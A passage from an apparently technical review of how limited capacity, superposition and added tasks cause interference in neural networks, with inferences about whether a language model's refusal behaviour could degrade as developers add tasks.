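For the comparison task, the natural feature is the hidden order of the 100 tokens. In a model that had learned the task, the researchers found a single direction in the first layer that encoded this order. When they replaced its value with the value from another example, the answer changed as expected from the order in 96% of cases, so the model was using that direction. For addition, they counted wave-like patterns called Fourier modes, which networks are known to use for this kind of arithmetic. Both kinds of feature appeared sooner and more clearly in larger models and in models that saw the task more often.

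The gradient evidence is weaker. For the neurons most involved in the comparison task, the researchers calculated the direction that would best improve the task and measured its cosine similarity to the updates from ordinary text (1 means identical directions, 0 perpendicular and −1 opposite). The similarity averaged 0.10 in the model with 20 million parameters, with a spread of 0.09, and almost exactly zero in the model with a billion, with a spread of 0.02. They interpret the larger value as random interference, since ordinary text has nothing to do with the task.

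A positive similarity means that an ordinary update moves these neurons in a direction that helps the task, at least for that step, so the average of 0.10 does not show ordinary text undoing the task. The large swings from batch to batch are better evidence of interference, because they suggest that text unrelated to the task keeps moving the neurons the task depends on. Random directions also tend to be closer to perpendicular in a wider network, so some of the difference would probably appear in any comparison of a narrow model with a wide one. This may be one way width reduces interference, but the measurements do not isolate it.

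*FOGO* (2026) gives more direct evidence of conflict, from image recognition. It describes a network trained on ten classes of image, with five of them cut to 10% of their data. The gradients of the rare and common classes pointed in partly opposite directions throughout training. At first the combined updates favoured the common classes, and the loss on the rare classes rose after each update. After about 200 steps, the network had little left to learn about the common classes, and the updates began to favour the rare ones. This fits the idea that common tasks stop interfering once a network has learned them, although the result is for one network on one image dataset.

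### Raising the frequency instead of the size

In the theorem, a feature's utility is a product that includes its task's frequency, so a developer can get the network to keep a feature by making its task more common. In the four-task example, raising C from 0.9% to 3% of the examples and scaling the other tasks down slightly raises the utility of C's first feature to 0.030. At width 7 the network still has to drop something, so it keeps that feature and drops B's third, which raises B's loss from 0 to 0.11.

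*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) describes a similar competition. Gu, Lyu and colleagues mixed biographies of fictional people into ordinary web text and trained models with the Pythia architecture on the mixture. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing about 320,000 people when biographies made up 25% of the mixture, and its accuracy began to climb steadily only above 30%. When they kept the mixture fixed and increased model size, recall rose abruptly from almost none of the biographies to most of them.

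Their explanation treats learning much like a knapsack problem, in which a model with limited capacity does best to use each additional unit where it reduces the average loss most. Biographies made up a quarter of the text, but each fact in them was rare, so using the capacity for web text reduced the loss more. The theory predicts that the frequency a fact needs to be learned falls as a power of model size, with an exponent of about 1.28. The measured exponent was 1.15. Similarly, in the published Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, larger models reliably answered questions about less popular subjects, though popularity is only a rough stand-in for frequency in the training data. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) also infers from fitted losses that the capacity given to each kind of data does not grow in equal proportion as models get larger.

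Training for longer helped much less than making each biography more frequent in the mixture. With biographies at 20% of the mixture, Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model on 512 billion tokens, 16 times the usual amount. It saw each biography about 3,000 times and still remembered almost none. But when they discarded half of a larger set of biographies before training another model, so that each remaining person appeared twice as often, accuracy rose from near zero to 37%. When they kept 62.5% of the biographies, accuracy stayed near zero. Rewriting real biographies in a compact form also made each fact more frequent, and in one case a model of the same size learned 20 times as many facts from the same share of biographies.

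If a model refuses badly and adding refusal examples helps, limited capacity may still have been part of the problem. More frequent examples can give refusal a larger share of the model's capacity even if the model is still full. The developer also needs to check what the model lost in exchange.

### Whether refusal behaves like an injected task

The two tasks that Huang and colleagues inserted into OLMo are arbitrary rules about unrelated tokens, chosen so that ordinary text would not teach them, and neither is a safety behaviour. Refusal overlaps much more with a model's other tasks. Refusing a request for help with a weapon requires understanding the request, and answering a question about the history of weapons requires much the same understanding.

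In the linear theory, overlap of this kind would protect a rare task. The proof that each task's loss depends on what the encoder drops also holds when tasks share features. If two tasks use the same feature, its utility is the sum of its utilities for each task. Suppose C's first feature were also A's third. After D arrives, its utility would be 0.009 + 0.070 = 0.079, above the 0.029 needed to stay, so the encoder would keep the feature however rare C was.

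That protection may not extend to the decision to refuse. In the simple network, every task has its own decoder, so two tasks can use one feature for different purposes without conflict. A language model uses the same parameters to produce refusals and helpful answers, so training that strengthens the link from understanding a request to answering it could weaken the link to refusing. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) gives a formula for this kind of damage when a network's features are fixed. If an update changes the parameters by Δ, the old task's loss rises by

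½ ΔᵀΣΔ,

where Σ records which features the old task uses and how strongly. An update that avoids those features does no harm, while a large change along a heavily used one does a great deal. Sharing can therefore keep a feature in the network and also expose the behaviour that relies on it. Which effect is stronger for refusal is an empirical question that the OLMo runs do not address.

The theory also assumes that every task appears throughout training at a fixed frequency. Developers usually teach refusal in a later stage, where they can include many examples of it. Refusals may then be easy to learn, but the model has already used much of its capacity for earlier data.

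Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, tested whether earlier data makes later data harder to learn. They trained language models with 100 million to a billion parameters on code, mathematics, German or Finnish for the first half of a run and mostly on English for the second. At every size, these models ended with a higher loss on English than models whose training included English from the start. But at a billion parameters, they generally had a lower average loss over English and the earlier material, so the average favoured the models that were worse at English.

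Replacing 30% of the updates throughout the run with batches of English recovered part of the difference without adding parameters. But the models that began with other data had seen only about half as much English, and these batches gave them more. Harwani and Zheng argue that each half was long enough for the models largely to converge. This makes a simple shortage of English a less likely explanation but does not rule it out. If the same pattern applied to safety training, a few refusal examples early in pretraining might make refusal easier to learn later.

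Capacity also affects how much a model forgets when it is trained on something new. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, fine-tuned two versions of a small model on Spanish while penalising changes in its predictions on text it had generated itself. The version that had been trained on 20 tokens per parameter improved in Spanish without getting worse in English. The version trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter had little spare capacity and could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other. In separate experiments with mathematics, larger models forgot less than smaller ones with the same initial loss, but replay reduced forgetting much more than size did. Replay would therefore be a better first step for protecting refusal than a larger, more expensive model.

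In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) measured the safety of models after removing or rephrasing harmful content from the start of pretraining, after 20% of the tokens or after 60%. With standard decoding, the later starts often produced the most robust models, and the advantage was clearest after fine-tuning on harmless data. With a decoding method that steers the model towards safer text, starting at the beginning worked better. The timing of safety data can therefore change how well a behaviour survives later training. The experiment kept the data sources fixed, so it cannot show whether a model loses a safety behaviour when developers add another task.

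## How many small circuits fit in one network

In the linear network that Huang and colleagues analysed, an encoder of width N could keep only N features, even when it stored blends of them. Networks with nonlinear neurons can store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap, which is called *superposition*, if most features are absent from most inputs. Overlap makes room for more tasks, but each task can then interfere with the others. Most estimates of how many tasks fit come from networks that researchers designed by hand, so they are better evidence of what a network could do than of what language models do.

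### Storing features

Researchers at Anthropic studied superposition in 2022 with toy models that had to compress many features into a few numbers and then recover them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) reviews that work and what followed. The smallest case it discusses has two features in one dimension.

A network can store two features in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is zero or positive. A ReLU neuron outputs its input if that is positive, and zero otherwise. If only one feature is present, ReLU(h) recovers f₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers f₂. If both are present and equal to 1, h is 0 and neither can be recovered. But if each feature independently appears in 1% of inputs, both appear in only one input in 10,000. The rarer the features, the closer ReLU recovery gets to perfect, whereas a linear readout always leaves at least half of each feature's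 variance unexplained.

In a larger network, each feature has its own direction in a space with too few dimensions for all the directions to be perpendicular. Reading one feature therefore also picks up a little of any overlapping feature that is present. A ReLU can remove this interference while it is small. If only a few features are present at a time, the number a layer can store grows exponentially with its width.

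### A large network made of small ones

A layer can store whether a request is in French and whether it concerns weapons, but detecting that both are true takes further computation. A network that computes in superposition does this with overlapping features and passes on the result in overlapping form, so any error becomes part of the next layer's input.

A construction published in 2024 and corrected in 2025 shows how a large network could run many small ones. Each small network, or *circuit*, does one job and has d neurons per layer. The large network has the same number of layers, with D neurons in each. If there are T circuits and Td is at most D, each circuit can have its own neurons, and the circuits don't interfere with each other. The construction is meant for larger T. It requires that at most z circuits, a small fraction of the total, are active on any one input, and that the rest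 output zero.

The construction copies each circuit neuron onto several neurons of the large network and reads its value by averaging the copies. Two neurons from the same circuit never share a neuron of the large network, because they are often active together. Two neurons from different circuits share at most one, so if a circuit neuron has six copies, interference from another circuit neuron affects only one of them. The allocation changes from layer to layer so that the same circuits do not keep interfering with each other.

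Noise arises in two steps. An active circuit puts its values on neurons that some inactive circuits also use, so those circuits read a small signal where they should read zero. Relative to the real signal, its typical size is about √(zd/D). The inactive circuits' weights are still in the network, though, and in the next layer they process this stray signal and pass the result to neurons that active circuits use. Since nearly all T circuits can contribute, this step multiplies the noise by about √(Td/D). From the second layer onward, the noise in an active circuit is therefore roughly

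√(zd/D) × √(Td/D) = √(zTd²/D²),

and by layer l it has grown to about √(l − 1) times that.

With D = 1,000, d = 10 and 1,000 circuits, one of them active, the stray signal is about 0.1. The second step multiplies it by 3.2, which gives noise of 0.32 against a signal of 1. These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, because the derivation drops constant factors.

The noise would be far worse without the flat part of the ReLU. A neuron that serves only inactive circuits receives an input at or below zero, so it outputs zero unless noise pushes that input above zero. If the noise is too weak to do so, it can pass only through neurons that an active circuit has switched on. If every neuron passed the noise, it would grow by a factor of 3.2 at each layer in this example, or about a hundredfold over four layers.

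The 2024 version missed this growth. It placed the circuits in random directions of the large network's main channel, and its noise estimate was right for one layer but too low for several. The corrected version confines each circuit to a small share of the neurons and strictly limits how much any two can overlap. The main conclusion, that the number of circuits grows with the number of parameters and not just the number of neurons, still holds. But the number that fit now falls faster as z, the number of circuits used at once, increases. It was proportional to 1/z in the 2024 version, and is proportional to 1/z² in the corrected one if every circuit has to work on every permitted input.

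### The bound for D = 1,000 and d = 10

The corrected bound is

T_max = Õ(D²/(z²d²)),

where the tilde means that the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. For a fixed number of active circuits, the number that fit therefore does scale as D²/d², up to those factors. The reason is easy to see from the parameter counts. Each layer of the large network has D² weights and each layer of a circuit has d², so the bound amounts to saying that the circuits together cannot have more parameters than the network that contains them.

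With D = 1,000 and d = 10, there is room for 100 circuits with their own neurons, while D²/d² is 10,000. Doubling the large network's width raises D²/d² to 40,000. With 10,000 circuits in the original network, though, the estimated noise is as large as the signal even when only one circuit is active, so 10,000 is not a usable capacity. If the unknown constant were 1, the logarithm would lower the limit for one active circuit from 10,000 to about 1,400.

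The formula for average noise gives the following values in the second layer, again with the constant and signal size set to 1.

| Circuits in the network | Noise with 1 active | Noise with 4 active | Noise with 10 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.16 |

### A test with rotating vectors

In a later test, the construction's designers set the weights of a network by hand. Each circuit had four neurons per layer. Two held an on/off switch, and the other two held a point in the plane, which the circuit rotated by a fixed angle at each layer if the switch was on. The network had a width of 1,000 and held 557 of these circuits, with six copies of every circuit neuron. That is 2.2 times as many circuits as would fit if each had its own neurons, but less than 1% of D²/d², which is 62,500 here.

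The circuits were supposed to perform five rotations in a row. On average they beat a baseline, which always guesses the mean, for the first three rotations, or the first four if only one circuit was active. The worst circuits failed earlier. With one circuit active, all 557 beat the baseline on the first two rotations. With two active, the first rotation was the only one on which they all beat it, and with three active, at least one circuit failed on the first.

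The theory mostly predicted the noise well while it was small. Beyond that, the noise grew much faster than predicted because it switched on neurons that should have stayed silent. Those neurons let through more noise, which switched on more neurons. The designers called this a "seizure", and it started with the switches of inactive circuits.

According to one of the designers, the theory holds when T(d/D)² is below about 0.004. At these widths that means fewer than 250 circuits, and 250 would fit without any overlap. At D = 1,000 and d = 10, the same threshold would allow only 40 circuits, while 100 would fit if each had its own neurons. Superposition would therefore fit more circuits only in networks more than 250 times as wide as their circuits. The threshold comes from one kind of circuit and a general-purpose design, and extra layers that clean up errors might keep the computation stable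 for longer. However, the designers doubted that they could fit many more independent circuits.

### A limit that does not depend on the design

A cleverer construction could reduce the noise, but for some families of tasks it could not improve much on the quadratic scaling. Adler and Shavit (2024) proved this with a counting argument in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. In one family, a network receives a list of features, each present or absent, and must produce m′ outputs, each of which reports whether two particular features are both present. The architecture is fixed, and the parameters determine which pair each output checks.

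The m′ pairs can appear in m′! different orders, and each order needs different parameters, so the parameters must hold at least log₂(m′!) bits. This grows like m′ log m′ and is about 8,500 bits for 1,000 outputs. If each parameter holds a constant number of bits and the weights form square matrices, a network with n neurons can compute at most O(n²/log n) such outputs. A similar bound holds if the network may make some mistakes. Adler and Shavit also designed a network that computes the outputs exactly with only about √(log m′) times the minimum number of neurons, so the bound is close to the best possible.

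The bound is more informative about growth than about how much room a particular model has. At eight bits per parameter, those 8,500 bits would fit in a 33-by-33 matrix. Shi and colleagues also stress that the bound applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any member of the family. A network with one fixed job can be smaller, and a known construction that outputs a result for every pair in a fixed order uses fewer neurons than the bound would suggest.

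### Whether trained networks compute this way

A proof that suitable weights exist does not show that training finds them. Hänni and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, showed that a linear readout can tell whether any two input features are both present even in suitable random networks. Finding such a readout in a trained model is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the result.

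The best-known evidence from training is in dispute. According to Shi and colleagues, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to apply the ReLU function separately to each of 100 features. The trained network had a lower loss than it would have had if it handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest. Braun and colleagues concluded that it was computing more functions than it had neurons.

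Bhagat and colleagues then found that the set-up had slightly changed the task. A fixed random embedding mixed the features together, so the network was partly learning to reproduce a linear mixture, which did not require extra nonlinear neurons. When they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared. Their curves came from single runs and they did not fully explain the mechanism, but the result undermines the original interpretation of the loss.

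Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained on the clean task and found that the outcome depended on how the loss penalised errors. With squared error, the network served half the features and dropped the rest. With the fourth power of the error, it served all 100 by giving each feature 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons and sharing each neuron among 10 to 12 features. When they moved one feature's activation pattern onto another feature's neurons, the output moved with it, so the network was using this code. Its outputs were only about 81% of their proper size, but its loss was a twenty-eighth of the loss from serving only half the features. Small networks can therefore learn to share neurons for computation, at least under a loss that penalises large errors heavily.

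In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a network to compute an output for every pair of its 100 inputs, usually with three inputs active at a time. Every neuron contributed to every output, even when there were enough neurons to give each pair its own. In the hand-designed constructions, by contrast, each circuit uses only a few neurons.

The difference may be due to depth. Newgas's network had only one layer of ReLU neurons, so noise never passed through a second one. One of the designers of the rotation test had also trained small one-layer networks, whose circuits spread out in the same way. When she added noise to the inputs to imitate a deeper network, the circuits used fewer neurons. She described this as very preliminary evidence.

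Language models may not be near these limits. In early attempts to split GPT-2 Small into independent parts, another of the designers rarely found more parts than a layer has neurons. Much of what a model learns also overlaps. Facts with the answer "Paris", for example, can share the neurons that produce it, so a model with thousands of apparent abilities might need far fewer separate circuits. If so, adding a task that resembles earlier ones would use little new capacity.

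### What overload would look like

In Newgas's network, noise rose for every pair as the number of neurons fell. This kind of overload is the easiest to notice in a language model's average loss, because every task gets worse together. A developer might still not realise that a safety behaviour had also got worse, but the higher loss would give them a reason to check.

The networks trained with squared error lost some features completely and kept the others intact. The form of the loss matters here. Suppose a network can either get half its features exactly right and miss the rest by 1, or share its capacity among all of them and miss each by 0.8. The average squared error is 0.5 for dropping half and 0.64 for sharing, so dropping is better. With fourth powers, the averages are 0.5 and 0.41, so sharing is better. Language models train on cross-entropy, which is neither of these, and the toy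 results do not show whether they would drop tasks or share capacity. If they drop tasks, they are most likely to drop those that reduce the average loss least, as in the simple network of Huang and colleagues.

A seizure is more abrupt, and it depends on the input. With the same weights, the rotation network worked acceptably on one input and broke down on another that activated more circuits. In a language model, a failure like this would barely affect the average loss if the inputs that caused it were rare.

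### Several circuits at once

Storing a circuit and activating one both add noise. In the formula for average noise, doubling the number of active circuits, z, has the same effect as doubling the number stored, T. In the worst-case bound, it has the same effect as quadrupling T. Adler and Shavit's construction grows by a factor of about v2ᵛ log m when v of the m input features can be present at once. Without the logarithm, that factor is 8 for two features, 160 for five and 10,240 for ten. Newgas estimated that the variance of the noise in his network grows with the square of the number of active inputs. When about 10 or more of 100 inputs were active, training often failed to find a proper solution, particularly when there were no more neurons than inputs. Some of the networks just added the two inputs together, so either one alone produced half the response of both.

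These studies did not measure safety behaviours in language models, so applying their results to those behaviours is an inference. A model might need a few circuits to recognise a harmful request in plain English and refuse it. If the same request came in French, inside a programming task, the model would also need circuits for French and for code. In the table above, going from 200 to 1,000 circuits raises the noise from 0.14 to 0.32 if one circuit is active, and from 0.45 to 1.00 if ten are. A refusal test that used only plain requests could therefore show a tolerable decline while the model failed to refuse requests that need more circuits.

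The inference has weak points. Even plain text probably activates many circuits, so the extra ones may matter less than the table suggests. A model that has seen many combined requests in training could also learn a single circuit for them. And if circuits do similar things, their errors can add up instead of partly cancelling, which would make the total error larger than the formula predicts.

### Safety and capability as directions

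*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, March 2026) applies the geometry of superposition directly to safety. The *alignment tax* is the capability that a model loses when developers make it safer. The paper defines this loss using directions in the space of a network's activations at one layer. Moving the activations along the safety direction makes the model safer, and each capability has a direction along which it improves fastest. Safety training shifts the activations by a limited distance B.

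Young's tax rate, τ, measures how much of the safety direction lies within the space that the capability directions span. With one capability at an angle α to safety, τ = cos²α. If training has a budget B, the largest safety gain that leaves every capability unchanged is B√(1 − τ). For one capability, that is all of B at 90 degrees, 87% at 60 degrees and 50% at 30 degrees. Because τ is a square, it measures how tightly safety and capability are coupled but not whether improving one harms the other. Young allows for cases in which a capability gain also improves safety.

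To predict what happens as models grow, Young divides the overlap into two parts. Some capabilities overlap with safety because of the tasks themselves. Knowledge of chemistry, for instance, may be inseparable from knowledge of how to make dangerous compounds. Others are unrelated to safety and overlap with it only because a network of limited width has to pack many directions together. If the m′ unrelated directions are random, then on average

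τ ≈ τ₀ + m′/d,

where τ₀ is the intrinsic part and d now stands for the width of the whole model. The second term follows from the fact that the squared overlap of two random directions in d dimensions averages 1/d.

Widening the model does not reduce τ₀, but it can reduce the second term. With 100 unrelated capabilities, going from 1,000 to 10,000 dimensions cuts that term from 0.1 to 0.01. If the number of capabilities also grows tenfold, the term stays at 0.1, so a larger model gains nothing on this measure if its number of capabilities grows in proportion to its width. This is a stricter limit than the one for circuits, whose number can grow roughly with the square of the width. However, Young's model measures the overlap between directions, while the circuit result measures the noise from computing with them.

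A developer who adds tasks to a model needs to know how much they could reduce safety. Young calculates how much safety training reduces capability and mentions the reverse case only in passing, but the same geometry suggests an answer. A shift of length B along a random, unrelated capability direction would change safety by about B/√d, where d is the width, and could either increase or decrease it. At a width of 1,000, the change would be about 3% of B. A hundred such shifts would typically change safety by about ten times as much as one, because many would cancel out. A capability that intrinsically overlaps with safety could do far more damage in a single step.

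The theory assumes that safety and capabilities correspond to straight directions, and that a single direction captures safety reasonably well. It describes small changes and average behaviour, so it does not cover deliberate attacks. Young also acknowledges that real models learn structured representations, not random ones. Several earlier experiments fit the theory, but he does not count them as evidence because other theories with an adjustable degree of trade-off would fit them too. He proposes measuring the tax on each task in models of increasing width. If the tax keeps falling, the overlap was due to packing, and a larger model would help. If it levels off, the overlap is intrinsic, and developers would have to change what they train the model to do.

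## Adding tasks to a model of fixed size

Several groups have tested what happens to a particular skill when a trained model has more tasks to learn, which developers cannot predict from estimates of how many circuits or directions fit in a network. The groups trained models on different numbers of tasks, using arithmetic, number sequences and simulated robots. None of them measured a safety behaviour, so any conclusion about refusal has to be inferred from their results.

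The results are also hard to interpret because adding a task usually changes other things. If the amount of training stays fixed, each task gets fewer examples. And a new task may help or hinder an old one because of what it involves, regardless of how many tasks there are.

### Addition in a model with 16 tasks

Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, created IntWorld, a collection of whole-number tasks such as addition, multiplication, comparing two numbers, summing the digits of a number and finding a greatest common divisor. They trained a small transformer, with four layers and roughly 3 million parameters, on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 of these tasks. Each larger set contained all the tasks in the smaller ones. The model's size and the length of training (20,000 updates of 64 examples each) stayed the same throughout.

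The transformer got 86.0% of addition questions right with eight tasks and 34.6% with 16. Both figures are averages over three random seeds, with standard deviations of about 8 and 2 percentage points, so the 51-point drop is far too large to be noise.

An average could easily hide this drop. If every other task's accuracy had stayed the same, the collapse in addition would have lowered the mean over 16 tasks by only about 3 points, and the mean would also have included the eight new tasks' scores for the first time. This is only an illustration, because Meng and colleagues do not claim the other tasks were unaffected. They report that models with fewer tasks did well on digit sums, comparison and successor (n + 1), but much worse on multiplication and adding up lists.

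Another measure improved as the number of tasks grew. Meng and colleagues froze each trained transformer and fitted linear probes, which are simple regressions, to its internal activations to predict the answers to questions from tasks the models had not trained on. The probes' R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the mean, rose from 0.200 with one training task to 0.371 with 16. The activations of the model trained on 16 tasks therefore revealed more about numbers in general, although that model was much worse at addition than the one trained on eight. A developer who used the probes to judge the model's overall performance would have missed the decline in addition.

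The probe scores also need a baseline. In a parallel set of experiments on permutations (orderings of a list), probes scored 0.215 on an untrained transformer, slightly higher than on a transformer trained on one task. They scored about 0.30 on transformers trained on eight or 16 tasks.

### How much the lost practice explains

In 20,000 updates, a model trains on 1.28 million examples, or about 160,000 per task with eight tasks and 80,000 with 16. Each task had about 490,000 training examples available, more than enough in both cases, but the model with 16 tasks trained on half as many addition examples as the model with eight.

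Less practice may explain the whole drop. But 3 million parameters may also be too few for 16 tasks, or one of the eight new tasks may have interfered with addition in particular. These explanations overlap. In the linear network that Huang and colleagues analysed, a task that makes up less of the training data also has lower priority for the network's capacity.

Meng and colleagues controlled for practice only when measuring a different outcome, which was how well each model could learn predecessor (n − 1), a task it had not seen, from 20 examples. The model with eight tasks reached 72.2% accuracy, and the model with 16 reached 21.0%. When they doubled the updates for the model with 16 tasks, so that it saw as many examples of each task as the model with eight had, its accuracy rose to 36.1%. The extra practice closed about 30% of the gap, which leaves capacity or the choice of tasks to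 explain the rest.

Accuracy on the predecessor task clearly depended on which other tasks the model learned. A model trained on four tasks, without successor, reached 0.3%. When Meng and colleagues removed successor from the set of eight, accuracy on predecessor fell from 72.2% to 16.6%, even though the model then trained slightly more on each of the seven remaining tasks. Results varied a lot between seeds, but successor, which is closely related to predecessor, probably made more difference than any other task.

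We don't know how far these results apply to addition, because learning a new task from 20 examples is different from retaining an old one. The 30% figure could be much higher or lower for addition. The model with 16 tasks and doubled training already exists, so testing it on addition would be an easy way to find out.

### Keeping the data per task constant

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, ran this kind of control on a different problem. Their training sequences used six symbols, and each task was a table of the probabilities that one symbol would follow another. Three main tables supplied 90% of the sequences, and between 1 and 1,024 minor tables shared the other 10%, so doubling the number of minor tables halved the data for each.

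A model can predict these sequences in two ways. It can memorise the tables, work out which one a sequence comes from and use that table to predict the next symbol, or it can count which symbols have followed which so far in the sequence, which also works for tables it has never seen. Yan and colleagues compared each model's predictions with an ideal version of each method. Their score is negative when the model is closer to retrieving memorised tables and positive when it is closer to counting.

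They then repeated the experiment but kept each minor table's share of the data constant, so the minor tables together took up more of the training as their number grew. All the models in the table below have a width of 128.

| Minor tables | Share of data per table (10% in total) | Score | Share of data per table (constant where possible) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5% | −4.15 | 0.16% | −1.28 |
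| 16 | 0.63% | −2.99 | 0.16% | −1.63 |
| 64 | 0.16% | −1.45 | 0.16% | −1.45 |
| 256 | 0.04% | +0.90 | 0.16% | −0.56 |
| 1,024 | 0.01% | +2.99 | 0.08% | +1.75 |

When the minor tables' total share of the training data was fixed, the model switched from retrieval to counting at about 150 minor tables. When each table's share was held constant instead, the model was still closer to retrieval with 256 minor tables. The last row doesn't keep that share constant, because 1,024 tables at 0.16% each would need 160% of the training data. It uses the closest run, which gave the minor tables 80% in total, or half the intended share each.

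Capacity also affected when the switch happened. With a fixed total, a network of width 32 switched at about 32 minor tables, and a network of width 512 switched at about 390. Making the network 16 times as wide therefore delayed the switch until there were about 12 times as many tables, but did not prevent it.

Yan and colleagues conclude that the shrinking data per task causes the switch, not the number of tasks, and that capacity only changes where it happens. The results support this fairly well up to 256 tables. With four minor tables, cutting each one's share from 2.5% to 0.16% changed the score by 2.9. Going from 4 to 256 tables at a constant share changed it by only 0.7.

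The run with 1,024 tables suggests that the number of tables matters too. Each table in that run had 0.08% of the data, the same share it would have in the fixed-total series with 128 tables. That is just below the number at which the model switched, so a model with 128 tables should still lean slightly towards retrieval. The model with 1,024 leaned clearly towards counting, perhaps because it had too little capacity to memorise so many tables. But the three main tables also supplied only 20% of its training data instead of 90%, which may have affected the result.

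This switch also differs from the collapse of addition, because models that count do better on tables they have never seen. They have gained a general method, even if they rely less on what they memorised. The experiment is most useful as a warning that a developer who doubles the number of tasks without increasing the amount of training may blame the new tasks for an effect caused by having less data on the old ones.

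Yan and colleagues also found that retrieval and counting can fail separately. In the middle layers, the two methods depended on nearly perpendicular directions. When the researchers removed the directions for the three main tables, the model lost all the benefit it got from context on those tables, but only 13% of the benefit on unseen ones. When they removed a different small set of directions, it lost 99.6% of the benefit on unseen tables and 2% on the main ones. A test that used only the main tables would have missed the almost complete failure on unseen ones.

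### Rules that fit in the network but are hard to learn together

Adding tasks can also cause a failure that neither scarce examples nor limited capacity explains well. The models in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) learn to continue number sequences. Each task is a rule that calculates the next number from the two before it, then takes the remainder after division by 127. One rule adds the last two numbers, so a sequence that starts with 1 and 2 continues with 3, 5 and 8. Another doubles the last number and adds three times the one before it, so the same start leads to 7, 20 and 61.

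In one version of the experiment, a tag before each number indicates which rule to use. A two-layer transformer learned 10 rules this way, and a four-layer one learned 20. The other version has no tags, so the model has to infer the rule from the numbers. In this version, the same two-layer network learned two rules but not three, while deeper or wider networks learned three. The researchers report results for four networks trained on four rules, including one with 12 layers and one four times as wide as the original. All four did well on the training sequences, but their accuracy on new sequences stayed near chance.

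In the version without tags, adding a rule did not reduce the training data for the others. Each rule had 16,129 possible pairs of starting numbers, and 70% of them went into the training set. Chen and colleagues measured training length in passes through the whole dataset, so adding rules made each pass longer. The networks failed even though they had plenty of examples of every rule.

They also had plenty of capacity. The paper proves, with explicit weights, that a two-layer transformer can follow any fixed set of such rules once it has seen four numbers. For four rules, the proof's formulas give a width of 16 and about 3,000 hidden neurons. The smallest network that failed was much larger, with a width of 1,024 and 8,192 hidden neurons. However, the proof uses a simplified transformer and does not show that training can find the weights.

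The strongest evidence comes from changing the order of training. Chen and colleagues started with two rules and added another each time the model reached 95% accuracy on new sequences, while continuing to train it on all the earlier rules. The two-layer network learned five rules this way, though it could learn only two when it trained on them all from the start. A four-layer network learned all 10 that they tried. When the networks trained on four rules at once, they evidently memorised the training sequences without finding the rules, although they had enough capacity for them.

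In a related experiment, in which some of the numbers were hidden, accuracy on the first rule dropped when a second was added, then recovered as the model continued to train on both. A developer would have missed the drop by testing only at the end, or mistaken it for a permanent loss by testing only before the recovery.

Refusal is more like the version without tags, because harmful requests have no label and a model has to recognise from the text alone that it should refuse. If the analogy holds, the difficulty of telling tasks apart could matter more than the number of tasks. But real requests usually contain much stronger clues about the task than a few numbers do.

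### When a little data does harm

Chen and colleagues also varied the amount of data for two rules separately. In one set of runs, a network learned the second rule from 30% of its possible examples when there was no data for the first. Adding 5% of the first rule's examples made the network fail on the second rule. The second rule had as much data as before, so something about the mixture must have caused the failure.

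Adding data from a second rule could also help the network learn the first. The network could not learn the first rule from 30% of its examples alone, but it could when the researchers added 50% of the second rule's examples. These comparisons come from a single random seed, though the researchers repeated one series of mixtures with four seeds and again found that performance did not improve steadily as they added data.

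A small new task may therefore do considerable damage to an old one. If language models behaved similarly, adding a few examples of a new task could harm an old one more than adding many. The paper does not test this on text, and the networks in these runs had only two layers.

The same paper also shows how the average loss can determine which method a model learns. Suppose each number in a sequence is the sum of the previous three. Subtracting the formula for one number from the formula for the next shows that each number is also twice the previous one minus the one four places back. This shortcut uses only two earlier numbers, but it doesn't work for the first prediction, which has no number four places back. Networks often learned the shortcut and did badly on that prediction, because low losses later in the sequence outweighed the early error in the average. In some mixtures of two rules,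 they got about 95% of all predictions right while failing at the first position.

Giving the first prediction 40 times as much weight in the loss made the networks learn the original rule, but they learned more slowly at later positions, where the shortcut would have been easier. The same approach could protect the opening tokens of a refusal, though it would probably also slow learning at later tokens.

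### A hundred and sixty robot tasks

The largest of these experiments, by number of tasks, is in *Mastering Massive Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Mixture-of-Expert Decision Transformer* (Kong, Ma and colleagues, 2025). Its models control simulated robots, such as an arm that moves objects or a four-legged body that runs in a given direction. The models learn from recorded attempts by predicting the next action, much as a language model predicts the next token.

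Kong and colleagues trained models on sets of between 10 and 160 tasks. They first trained a separate model on each task to measure its difficulty, then chose sets with about the same average difficulty and the same proportions of each kind of robot. Worse results on the larger sets are therefore unlikely to be due to harder tasks.

Scores fell as the number of tasks grew. On a scale from 0 to 100, a standard model with 1.47 million parameters scored 82.4 on 10 tasks, 65.1 on 80 and 61.5 on 160. Increasing its size to 173 million parameters raised the score on 160 tasks to 71.7, still lower than the small model's score on 10 tasks. Scores improved little above about 20 million parameters.

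The small model's average score fell by about a quarter as the number of tasks rose from 10 to 160, but the average again hid a large difference between groups of tasks. Half of the 160 tasks involve running in a given direction or at a given speed, and on these the score fell from 94.5 to 87.4. On the other half, which are harder and more varied, it fell from 70.8 to 35.5.

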